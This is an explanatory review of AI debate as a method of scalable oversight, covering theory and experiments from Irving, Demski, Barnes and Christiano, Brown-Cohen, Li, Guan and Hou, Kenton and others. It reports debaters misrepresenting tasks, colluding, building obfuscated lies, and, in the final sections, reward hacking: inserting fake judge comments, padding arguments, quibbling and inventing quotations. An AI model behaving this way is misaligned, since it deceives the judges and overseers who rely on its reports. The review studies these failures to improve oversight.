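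A useless debate can leave a real judge worse off, though a judge who reasons perfectly can ignore it. Chen and colleagues tested this by having language models look for mistakes in GPT-4's answers to three kinds of task. They compared debaters who competed for the judge's vote, tried to reach a consensus, or worked together to give the judge better information. The scores in the table are averages over ten runs, range from 0 to 100, and give more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

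| Pair of models | Better model alone | Competing | Seeking consensus | Collaborating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

For every pair of models, competition did much worse than a single model. Competing debaters misrepresented the requirements of the task and made overconfident claims. Debaters seeking consensus tended to repeat each other, and a strong model sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one. Collaboration did better than competition and consensus-seeking for every pair, but GPT-4o mini collaborating with the weaker Mistral Small still did worse than GPT-4o mini alone.

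In the collaborative method, which Chen and colleagues call ColMAD, each debater tries to add what the other has missed, accepts the other's correct points, looks for weaknesses in its own claims and states how confident it is. A program checks that any passage a debater quotes appears in the text. The models debate only if their first answers differ. Competing debaters had to debate every case, but when Chen and colleagues let them also skip the debate if their first answers agreed, they still did worse than collaborating debaters.

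The experiment is good evidence that telling current models to win an argument can make them less useful to a judge. It is weaker evidence about rewards, because nobody trained the models on the outcome of their debates. The three methods differ in their prompts, and only the collaborative one includes the quote check, so some of its advantage may come from that check rather than from cooperation.

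Chen and colleagues also rank the methods in theory, with collaboration first and competition last. But they judge competition by its worst equilibrium and collaboration by its best, which makes the ranking much less informative. They define a collaborating debater's utility as the amount of information its message adds about the true answer. To compute this reward, a designer needs to know the true answer or find a substitute, as peer prediction tries to do. Chen and colleagues leave training with this reward to future work. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty and decided against it. Without an independent test of honesty, the debaters could collude by telling lies that fit together. A zero-sum reward at least gives each a reason to expose the other's lies.

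### What evidence changes

What a debater can show depends on the truth in the examples of the digits, the bridge, the five aspects and the minimum wage, but not in the debates that Chen and colleagues analyze. A debater arguing that a 3 is an 8 can reveal only the pixels of a 3. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

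The debaters may not have to show much of their evidence. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people, Alice and Bob, see a photograph of a cat or a dog and make claims about it to a judge who can't see it. Each of them may reveal one pixel. If Alice says a pixel is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can treat her claim as true. Nearly every statement in a long conversation can therefore go unverified while lying remains risky. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie when they played the game, but they didn't run a formal experiment.

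However, a judge who can check a few statements may do worse than one who can't check any. Suppose that she picks the right side 95% of the time just by reading the debate. Each debater makes ten statements. The honest one gets a minor date wrong. The liar makes nine true statements that are beside the point and a false one on which the whole case rests. The judge now checks one statement from each debater at random, and if only one of them passes, she sides with the debater who made it. This happens in 18% of debates, and half the time it is the honest debater who fails. In the other 82% she relies on her reading. Her accuracy falls to

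0.82 × 95% + 9% ≈ 87%.

The judge goes wrong by giving a fact-check too much weight, not by using one. She trusts a liar more for making a true but irrelevant statement and an honest debater less for getting a date wrong. A fact-checker who has only a document may also reject a true statement because the document confirms its main point but not a detail the debater added. ColMAD's quote check can show that a passage is in the text, but not that it is relevant to the question.

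If the judge could check all twenty statements, she would find both errors and could ask which one matters. Since she can check only one, she does better to let the opponent choose it. The honest debater knows which of the liar's statements the case depends on and has an incentive to point to it, as Bob does with Alice's primes. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Bob also directs the judge to a flawed part of a false claim. The protocol guarantees that he can find one efficiently for every question. If the guarantee held only on average, the debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of questions.

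## Debates that reward each claim, estimate or concession

When the judge's final choice is the only reward, a debater caught in a lie has nothing to lose by telling another. This reward also favors honesty only if the honest debater can say what is wrong with a false argument. Bob could refute Alice's count of the primes because he could count them himself, so he always knew which half of the range contained the mistake. But a liar can build an argument in which nobody, not even the liar, can find the mistake.

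### Free concessions

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes scoring every turn so that a beaten debater prefers to concede. One of two AI systems makes a proposal, and they then take turns objecting to what the other has just said. After each turn, the debate has some chance of ending. The judge assesses each objection as she hears it, assuming that nobody will refute it. If it seems decisive, the debater who made it gets 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets 0 for that turn.

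In Demski's example, a user asks what to do with a $100 bill. The first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the user may soon have to move to an apartment that doesn't allow pets, and suggests bringing donuts to work instead. The judge agrees with the second AI, so the first has −2 and the second has 1. The first AI replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the user's colleagues are too health-conscious for donuts. The judge now agrees with the first AI, the second concedes, and both finish on −1. If the second AI had conceded at once, both would have finished on 0.

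Suppose a debater knows that its opponent is right, but could tell a convincing lie. Let p be the chance that the debate ends straight after the lie, and suppose the opponent will otherwise refute it. On average, the lie earns

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is negative as long as p is below ½. With p at 0.1, the debater expects −0.8 from lying and 0 from conceding. If a refuted objection cost only 1 point, the lie would earn 1 − (1 − p) = p, so the debater would always do better to lie and hope for the last word. The penalty therefore has to be larger than the reward, which means that the game can't be zero-sum. Because the points add up over the debate, a debater that has already lied also has no special reason to keep lying. It faces the same choice on its next turn as a debater that has been honest throughout.

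The larger penalty can also discourage honest objections. A debater gains 1 for exposing a lie but then loses 2 if the opponent gives a convincing false reply, so it should object only if the chance of such a reply is below ½. Otherwise it does better to concede, and an opponent who expects this can safely open with a lie. Honest debaters also concede quickly, since they have no reason to object to a good proposal. A designer who sees many short debates therefore can't tell whether the debaters are honest or deterred by the penalty, and she gets few refutations to train them on.

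Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued that debates should stay zero-sum, and Demski quotes his example of a debater who notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but would create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point it out if confusion leads to a draw, but not if it makes both debaters lose. Demski's rule doesn't penalize confusion, but each successful objection lowers the two debaters' combined score by 1 point, so they have a shared interest in not objecting to each other.

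In the comments on the essay, Rohin Shah objected that ordinary zero-sum debate is enough under Demski's own assumption that every dishonest argument has an honest refutation the opponent can find. If honest arguments don't always have convincing false replies, a liar can prolong the debate but will eventually run out of things to say and lose. Demski replied that honest arguments might always have such replies. The result would then depend on who spoke last, and a debater who deserved to lose could get an even chance by carrying on.

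Shah answered that no scoring rule could help in that case. If a debater can convincingly refute any statement, true or false, the judge's reactions don't distinguish honesty from dishonesty, so honesty can't be the only equilibrium. Demski agreed and added a note saying that the essay gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. Demski still hoped that false refutations would be harder to find than honest ones, so that training might reach honesty first, though that would help a zero-sum debate too.

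However this dispute is resolved, Demski's game has the advantage that both debaters are supposed to be honest, so a designer who can detect lies could penalize every lie she found. In a debate where the second speaker must oppose a correct answer, the same penalty would leave that speaker with nothing to say.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. The researchers repeatedly changed the rules to stop dishonest debaters from exploiting them, and some changes affected the rewards.

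Debaters who were rewarded only for winning had a reason to exaggerate their confidence. Suppose a statement has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater reports 98% while the other reports 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the higher probability to the actual outcome, the debater who exaggerates wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead used a logarithmic proper scoring rule, which serves the same purpose as the Brier score. Under this rule, the debater who exaggerates scores about 0.02 more than the honest one if the statement is true but about 5.3 less if it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

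Under another change, debaters lost a small part of their score for choosing which claim to discuss next, because a dishonest debater could otherwise keep returning to the same question. A third change, cross-examination, was meant to counter AI debaters that exploit ambiguous wording. The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which has no access to what was said afterwards and so can't pick whichever meaning later became convenient.

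None of the changes dealt with obfuscated arguments. In an obfuscated argument, a few mistakes make the conclusion false, and both debaters know it is false, but neither can locate the mistakes. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors and splits this into two claims, that there are none below some number X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. If it could always tell which, it could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. But it can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof that the quick test works.

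Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to succeed, since a judge might see that the proof is much easier to check than the claim about factors. But they give a general recipe that works on less suspicious material. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. The debater can divide each claim in the same way, and after ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false. Anyone who checks a claim at random has less than a 0.1% chance of finding the false one, and the debater doesn't know which one it is either.

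Honest arguments about physics could look much the same. They had dozens of steps, and a mistake in any of many could have ruined them. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single step. Experts also know many things through experience that they can't easily turn into steps a layperson could check.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find a flaw in it whenever its conclusion was wrong. The argument therefore has to be either short enough to check or robust, meaning that its conclusion is right unless it contains many mistakes. Later protocols have used both approaches.

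### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposes a protocol in which one debater, Alice, writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could check. The other debater, Bob, may name one step that he says is wrong. The judge checks only that step, and her decision about it settles who wins.

An honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, because every step he could point to is correct. An honest Bob beats a lying Alice, even if she has unlimited computing power, because he only has to check her steps until he finds a wrong one. Honesty is therefore the dominant strategy for both, although the debate still rewards only winning. "Doubly efficient" means that the protocol limits the work of both the debaters and the judge. Honest debaters need only slightly more computation than the argument itself takes. With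 cross-examination, the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgments, however long the argument is.

People often disagree about such judgments, so a second version of the protocol asks Alice to predict what share of people would agree with her. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out a study, saying its method is clearly flawed, and predicts that three quarters of people would agree. If Bob challenges this step, a group of human raters judges it, and Alice wins if the share who agree with her is close enough to three quarters. In this version, the honest debater is guaranteed to win only 60% of the time, but repeating the debate raises that figure.

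The second version also requires that small errors don't add up. If no single judgment changes by more than some small amount, the probability of the final answer can change by at most K times that amount. The number of human judgments needed grows with K². In an argument of a million steps, K could be as large as a million, and the judge would then have to make far more judgments than the argument has steps. For such an argument, the protocol saves effort only if K is well below 1,000, the square root of a million.

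The harder limitation to overcome is that Alice has to write everything out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI system may reach an answer through short reasoning, while a version of that reasoning that a person could check is too long for the system to produce. Barnes and Christiano's experts had a similar difficulty.

The judge's time is much less of an obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits of a debate she must inspect to decide it correctly. If a circuit with s logic gates could compute the answer, she needs at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is about 33 for a billion gates. But this bound covers only what she reads, and doesn't make it any easier for Bob to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

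### Estimating instead of refuting

Prover-estimator debate, first published in 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the current version, which works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is "yes".
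2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and divides the question into smaller claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. Alice chooses one of them, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for that claim.
5. At the last level, a human judge decides whether the chosen claim is true.

Alice earns a small reward at the start if Bob's estimate agrees with her answer. After that, the debate rewards her for catching Bob in an inconsistency. If she says that his estimate is too low, she gets

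weight × (new value − Bob's earlier estimate),

and if she says it is too high, she gets the same amount with the sign reversed. The new value is what Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims imply about the larger one or, at the last level, the judge's answer. Whatever Alice gets, Bob loses, so the game is zero-sum. The weight increases by a factor ρ at each level and reaches 1 when the judge answers.

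The factor ρ also measures how stable an argument has to be. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probability of each smaller claim produce an error of at most ρε in the larger one. Suppose a drug works if most of 12 studies support it, and 8 do. At least 2 of the 8 must be wrong to overturn the result. If Bob doubts 2 of the 8 at random, he lowers each study's probability by only ¼ but always removes the majority, so ρ is 4.

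The table shows Alice's average rewards in this example if she is honest, the drug works, and the judge can check any single study.

| What Bob does | At the start | For the 12 studies | From the judge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth throughout | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Denies that the drug works, then is honest about the studies | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Denies that the drug works, then doubts 2 of the 8 at random | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

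Bob saves 1/16 at the start by lying but loses 1/4 later. Keeping his estimates consistent only delays the loss, so honesty is his best reply.

Suppose there are 99 studies and exactly 50 support the drug. Bob can deny that it works and say that 1 of the 50 must be wrong, without knowing which. He therefore gives each of the 50 a 0.98 probability of being right. When the judge confirms the study Alice chooses, Alice gets only 0.02, which is less than the 1/16 that Bob saved by lying. An unstable argument can therefore lose even when it is true.

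The same tactic protects an honest Bob from obfuscation. Suppose Alice gives him 100 claims, and neither of them knows which one is false. He gives each a probability of 0.99. If she says that one of his estimates is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she gains nothing on average. Alice does better by telling the truth with a stable argument, which guarantees her an average of 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of times the question is divided.

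The protocol doesn't distinguish a true but fragile argument from an obfuscated one, and it doesn't reliably reward Alice for either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes some true answers lose without letting false ones win.

### What a leader-follower guarantee requires

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a lying Alice does badly by proving that, for each strategy she might use, Bob has a reply whose probabilities she can't distinguish from the truth. To construct this reply, they start with a set of probabilities for Bob. Whenever a test based on Alice's strategy could distinguish these from the right answers, they adjust them to defeat that test, and they prove that this ends after a limited number of adjustments. Nobody could carry out this construction, because each adjustment uses the right answers, but it shows that a reasonably small strategy for Bob exists.

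Whether the strategy is small enough depends on how many claims Alice produces at a time. With q claims, the bound on its size includes the factor q × 2³𐞥, which is over 800 billion for the 12 studies. Alice should therefore divide a question into only a few claims at a time.

Bob's reply may have to change whenever Alice's strategy does. The guarantee is for a Stackelberg (leader-follower) equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob finds his best reply to it. Alice can predict that reply, and her best strategy is to answer correctly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend imitating this in training by updating Bob several times for each update to Alice. Researchers have since tried to train models with the protocol.

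Under their theorem, Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. To guarantee 95% with ρ = 4 and five levels, ε has to be 0.01. Then, on all but about one question in 410,000, Alice must be able to answer every claim and her arguments must be stable. Both debaters must also get within about 0.0000024 of their best possible reward. No actual training run is likely to meet these conditions, but they are only sufficient conditions, so training might succeed without them.

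The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so Alice could still gain by lying on a few of them. But researchers can use her average reward to check whether training has worked, which they can't do with win rates in Irving and colleagues' debates. If Bob plays well and Alice often gives wrong answers, her average reward falls below a known level.

The first version of the proof mistakenly defined stability using the probability of each claim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected the definition to use the probability of each claim by itself. With Jonah Brown-Cohen, they also designed a new protocol that handles the same class of problems with a stronger guarantee.

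### Rejecting fragile arguments

Li and colleagues' protocol returns to a single reward for winning. Alice answers a question, divides it into smaller claims and says which of them are true. Everyone has agreed in advance on how the smaller claims determine the answer, for example by majority. Bob then works out how sensitive the answer is to mistakes about those claims, and Alice loses at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks one claim at random, and Alice has to defend what she said about it in the same way. At the last level, the judge checks a single claim, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

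Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because 8 of 12 published papers support it. If she is wrong, at most 6 papers support it, so at least 2 of her 8 don't. Even if Bob doesn't know which ones, he can pick one of the 8 at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of catching her. The table applies the same reasoning to other arguments.

| What Alice says | Fewest false claims if her answer is wrong | Bob's lowest chance of picking one | Sensitivity |
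|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 papers support it | 2 of 8 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 66 of 99 papers support it | 17 of 66 | about 1/4 | about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support it | 1 of 50 | 1/50 | 50 |
| All 1,000 steps of a proof are correct | 1 of 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1,000 |

If the limit is 4, Alice loses as soon as she relies on 50 of 99 papers, even if all 50 are sound. A single bad paper would overturn her answer, and Bob would have to check every one to rule that out.

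The measure in the last column is called fractional block sensitivity, and for any argument it equals the ρ of prover-estimator debate. To calculate it, Bob gives each smaller claim a weight of zero or more. The weights must add up to at least 1 over every set of claims that would change the answer if they were all wrong. The sensitivity ρ is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition. For the 12 papers, Bob gives a weight of ½ to each of the 8 that Alice relies on and zero to the rest, for a total of 4.

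Bob then picks each claim with a probability equal to its weight divided by ρ. If Alice's answer is wrong, her mistakes about the smaller claims together change the answer, so their weights add up to at least 1. Bob therefore picks one of her mistakes with probability at least 1/ρ. This works for any rule that combines smaller claims into an answer, not only for majorities.

### Honesty on every question

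In Li and colleagues' protocol, an honest Alice who has a stable argument wins every debate, whatever Bob does, so a single loss is enough to reject her answer. If her answer is wrong, an honest Bob has at least a fixed chance of catching her in each debate, whatever her strategy. Repeating the debate can bring his chance of catching her at least once close to 1. Bob's method depends only on the argument he is given, so he doesn't have to learn a new reply when Alice's strategy changes.

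This makes honesty a dominant strategy here, whereas in prover-estimator debate it is only part of a leader-follower equilibrium. The guarantee holds for each question separately, not just on average. But it requires the honest debater to find a stable argument and answer every claim in it. If she can find only fragile arguments for a true answer, she loses by being honest.

Prover-estimator debate may still give Bob better incentives once Alice has become honest. In the drug example, Bob lost more by lying to an honest Alice than by telling the truth. In Li and colleagues' protocol, he loses to an honest Alice whatever he does, so the reward no longer gives him a reason to choose claims carefully. Honesty remains dominant because dominance allows ties, as it did with Fan and Toni's lowest honesty reward. But Bob might stop choosing carefully and then fail to catch Alice if she started lying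 again. A designer would probably have to keep training him against dishonest opponents or have a program make the random choices.

### The cost of checking

Bob's chance of catching a lie shrinks with each level. Suppose that the soundness of each paper depends on 12 other papers, and theirs on 12 more, giving three levels. If every answer has a sensitivity of 4, Bob has to pick a false claim three times in a row, and his chance of doing so is at least (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. With sensitivity ρ and d levels, the probability is at least 1/ρᵈ, so the number of debates needed is on the order of ρᵈ. To catch a lie with 99% probability in this example, Alice and Bob would need up to 293 debates.

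That is still fewer than the 1,728 claims at the bottom of the tree. The saving is much greater with 99 papers at each level, of which Alice says 66 are sound. The tree then has 970,299 claims at the bottom, but the sensitivity is slightly lower, so 293 debates are still enough. But if every claim in the tree had to be true, the sensitivity would equal the number of claims at each level, and random choice would save nothing.

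Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better without knowing more about how people judge. Their proof considers a checker that can see Alice's whole tree and ask about any claim at the bottom. If it rarely asks about some set of claims that would change the final answer, it usually can't tell whether the judge disagrees with Alice about that set. When every division has a sensitivity of at least ρ, such a set exists unless the checker asks enough questions. To be right with probability 1 − ε, it must ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ questions. In the example with three levels, a checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 questions.

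This limit assumes that the claims at the bottom are all different, and it counts the questions Bob answers himself by predicting what the judge would say. It is therefore consistent with the small number of human judgments in doubly-efficient debate, where Bob examines every step himself and only the judge's work stays constant. The limit applies to each argument, not only the worst ones. If the most stable argument for an answer has a sensitivity of ρ at every division, checking that answer this way takes about ρᵈ questions.

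### Judgment as a black box

Both the protocol and the limit treat human judgment as a black box. The debaters and the checker can get a judgment on a question, but they can't examine the reasoning behind it or use any pattern that connects judgments on different questions. Earlier theoretical work on debate made the same assumption.

Computer scientists have much stronger methods for computations with a known program, and these methods use the program itself. Some let a weak checker verify the work of a single powerful system without an opponent. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate uses competing debaters because the main theorems behind these methods are false when part of the computation is a black box. Applying the methods to human judgment would be like reading the code of the judge's mind, which Li and colleagues think is implausible. They suggest that something short of full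 access to that code might still help, or that a protocol could make more use of Bob's ability to solve the problems Alice can solve.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes the need for a second debater by assuming more about the computation or the judge. According to Li and colleagues, its methods work if the result stays correct despite errors in a small share of the judge's answers, or if those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition also implies low sensitivity. For example, if the result stays correct despite errors in 5% of the answers, its sensitivity is at most about 20. But these methods require a fixed description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Alice can develop her argument during the debate.

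The agreed rule for combining claims needs as much scrutiny as Alice does. If most published papers on a subject share the same bias, Alice can honestly report their findings, pass the sensitivity test and win with a false conclusion. Li and colleagues assume that the rule gives the right answer whenever the smaller claims are right, and that people can easily check this, but checking it may be harder than judging a single paper.

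Everyone agrees on how the steps of a mathematical proof combine, but one wrong step can ruin the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

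## Whether AI systems trained on these rewards become honest

Even if a designer could meet every condition in these proofs, so that honesty earned the highest reward, a model trained on that reward might not become honest. Training might never find the honest strategy, because it can only reinforce behavior the model has tried. The model might also acquire aims of its own and pursue the reward only when doing so serves those aims. Longer training could help a model find the honest strategy, but it wouldn't necessarily reveal an aim the model had never had occasion to act on.

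### A prover and an estimator that hardly learned

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate, in which Alice divides a claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Each debate was about whether a particular answer was right for a question from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters. Two much stronger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge.

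Training ran for up to 100 rounds and imitated the leader-follower order recommended in the theory. In every round, Guan and Hou updated Bob using the Brier score of his estimates against the judge's verdicts. They updated Alice by reinforcement learning every fifth round, at most 20 times in total. Alice was rewarded for exposing Bob's errors and for reaching correct answers, and penalized for drifting from the original model.

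Neither Alice nor Bob improved much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his Brier score fluctuated. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and she barely diverged from the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, Alice's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Bob put every probability near 0.5, even though he could read the passage.

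The results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's abstract, which describes agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses or collapse into uninformative play. Bob's estimates were uninformative, but a model that doesn't understand the passage would give similar estimates without any strategic reason. Alice changed too little to have settled on a new strategy. Guan and Hou also report results only for the trained pair and an untrained one, so ordinary debate might have failed just as badly under the same conditions.

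Bob's reward probably isn't why he failed to learn. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, and he got the judge's verdicts on individual claims, which is more direct help than the original protocol gives him. A weak model, noisy verdicts and too little training are likelier reasons. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is not merely a matter of scale, but they also list small models and shallow debates among its likely causes. They suggest training Bob on a fixed set of well-formed claims until his estimates are reliable, and only then letting Alice play against him. They didn't test obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol is supposed to solve.

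### When players learn an equilibrium

Game theory has results about when players learn to play an equilibrium. Many concern players who minimize regret, as the programs in Kolumbus and Nisan's games did. A player's regret is how much better it would have done by playing the best single move in every round. If both players in a zero-sum game bring their average regret close to zero, their average play approaches an equilibrium.

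Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, ask whether debaters could do this when each move is a statement in ordinary language. With N possible statements, standard methods need an amount of computation that grows with N, which is hopeless. They describe methods whose average regret after T rounds is at most about

√(ln N / T),

leaving out a constant factor. If a statement is 1,000 bits long, N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and ln N is about 693. With rewards between 0 and 1, an average regret of 0.05 would then take about 277,000 rounds, which is a lot but not impossible for a computer.

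The guarantee assumes that the debater has an oracle that finds the best of all N statements against everything the opponent has said so far. The oracle must also add random noise to the rewards, because without it no efficient method can keep regret low in general. A language model would have to serve as the oracle, and Guan and Hou's Alice evidently could not do this. Even with a perfect oracle, the debaters would learn an equilibrium of the game that the judge's decisions define, so if the judge believes a certain kind of lie, they will learn to tell it.

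The paper's experiment tests only the value of noise. GPT-3.5 acted as both debaters and as a judge that couldn't see the passage, on 100 of the easier QuALITY questions. The judge chose the right answer more often (p = 0.045) when the debaters saw blurred scores and gave more random replies. This is weak evidence because this combination was the best of three ways of adding noise, the test was one-sided, and no model was trained.

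In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak, Sabato and Urner drop the assumption that debaters know how the judge will react. Their debaters answer a series of questions and see the judge's verdicts but never the right answers. In one example, the same yes-or-no question is asked every round, and Alice chooses an answer and one of two arguments. One argument is sound and leads the judge to the right answer whatever Bob says. The other is empty, and if Alice uses it, the judge sides with Bob. Neither debater knows at first which argument is sound or what the right answer is. Alice repeats the same answer and argument as long as they win, and otherwise tries another combination.

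Suppose Bob tries to minimize his losses in the worst case, which is that Alice gives the right answer with the sound argument every time. He then loses every round whatever he does, so by this standard all his strategies are equally good, including always agreeing with her. If he always agrees and she happens to start with the wrong answer and the empty argument, she wins every round and never discovers the truth. She starts this way with probability 1/4, so on average they are wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds, however long they play.

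If Bob minimizes regret instead, he has to object, because regret counts only the rounds that he could have won. Alice then loses an average of 1.5 rounds before she finds the right answer and the sound argument. The example shows that a designer can't infer whether Bob will object from a worst-case guarantee about his losses. It doesn't show that rewarding debaters for winning is a mistake, because a successful objection in any single round is worth the same to Bob under both standards.

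Low regret isn't always enough either. In another of their examples, opposed debaters who minimize their worst-case regret can be wrong half the time, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake. But the theory assumes that cooperating debaters already want to find the right answer. A designer would have to give them that aim through rewards, which brings back the risk of collusion that worried Irving and colleagues.

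The theory also shows that an unreliable judge can cause debaters to make more mistakes than the judge does. In one construction, cooperating debaters make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they face, as long as every verdict is correct. If the judge gets an average of 100 verdicts wrong, any pair of debaters can be made to give at least 150 wrong answers on average. More generally, if debaters can't avoid d mistakes with a reliable judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k × d. By comparison, when a learner is shown the answers directly and k of them are wrong, the best methods make only slightly more than k mistakes if k is large. Debaters do worse because they use each verdict to predict how the judge will react to other arguments.

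### Judging debates between untrained debaters

Most experiments have tested whether debate helps a judge, without training the debaters to win. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns between people did not significantly help judges answer QuALITY questions. Carro and colleagues recount that later studies had more success when the debaters could see a text and the judge couldn't. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that such debates worked better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and helped more when the researchers selected for persuasive arguments.

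Also in 2024, Kenton et al., in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, confirmed debate's advantage over consultancy on all their tasks. Debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone on questions about a hidden text, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks. When the models could choose which answer to defend, a debate was less likely than a single consultant to convince the judge of a wrong answer.

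The judges in Carro and colleagues' study were at a disadvantage because they had less expertise than Claude Opus 4.5, not because a text was hidden from them. The design ensured that about half of the judges began with a mistaken view of the general topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

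Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss the debate in small groups. When all the judges in a group were the same model, those initially in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one. The pattern reversed in groups of different models. This matters for training because a designer who needs thousands of verdicts an hour will use AI judges, and copies of one model may share weaknesses.

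### What happens when winning is the reward

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), an early experiment, trained a model by having it debate itself. The model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so its reward could make the judge more accurate but couldn't make the model honest. *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) instead uses debates to train a weak model that then supervises a stronger one.

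The best evidence so far comes from Kenton and colleagues. In their setup, Alice solves a mathematics problem and Bob argues that her solution is wrong. They trained a model roughly in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the weaker Flash Lite as the judge. For comparison, they also trained Alice without Bob, and with an answer key in place of the judge. The table shows her highest accuracy on problems she hadn't trained on.

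| What decides Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge, after reading her solution | 72.6% |
| The judge, after also reading Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| An answer key | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is small, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate how certain it is. More importantly, without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell. She learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained them. The judge's own reviews shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak and these tricks did not appear, although she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared that a problem was flawed.

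Bob did not become honest. His instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was 1 minus Alice's, so he lost the debate whenever he confirmed one. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, when he had learned to quibble over the wording of problems. When his instructions were instead to attack Alice's solution, he ended up behaving the same way. The theory predicts this for a debater whose side is fixed, because an honest Bob can only lose when Alice is right.

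Bob also needed a word limit. Without one, he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was swayed by length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it. They note that in other experiments on easier mathematics problems, Alice's accuracy rose while her critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

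With a weaker judge, whose private reasoning was turned off and whose answers were limited to fewer than 50 words, Bob began to bluff. He invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question. When Alice could reply to him, her accuracy recovered to nearly what it had been with the stronger judge. But her replies used capital letters and accused Bob of misconduct, so they weren't models of honest argument.

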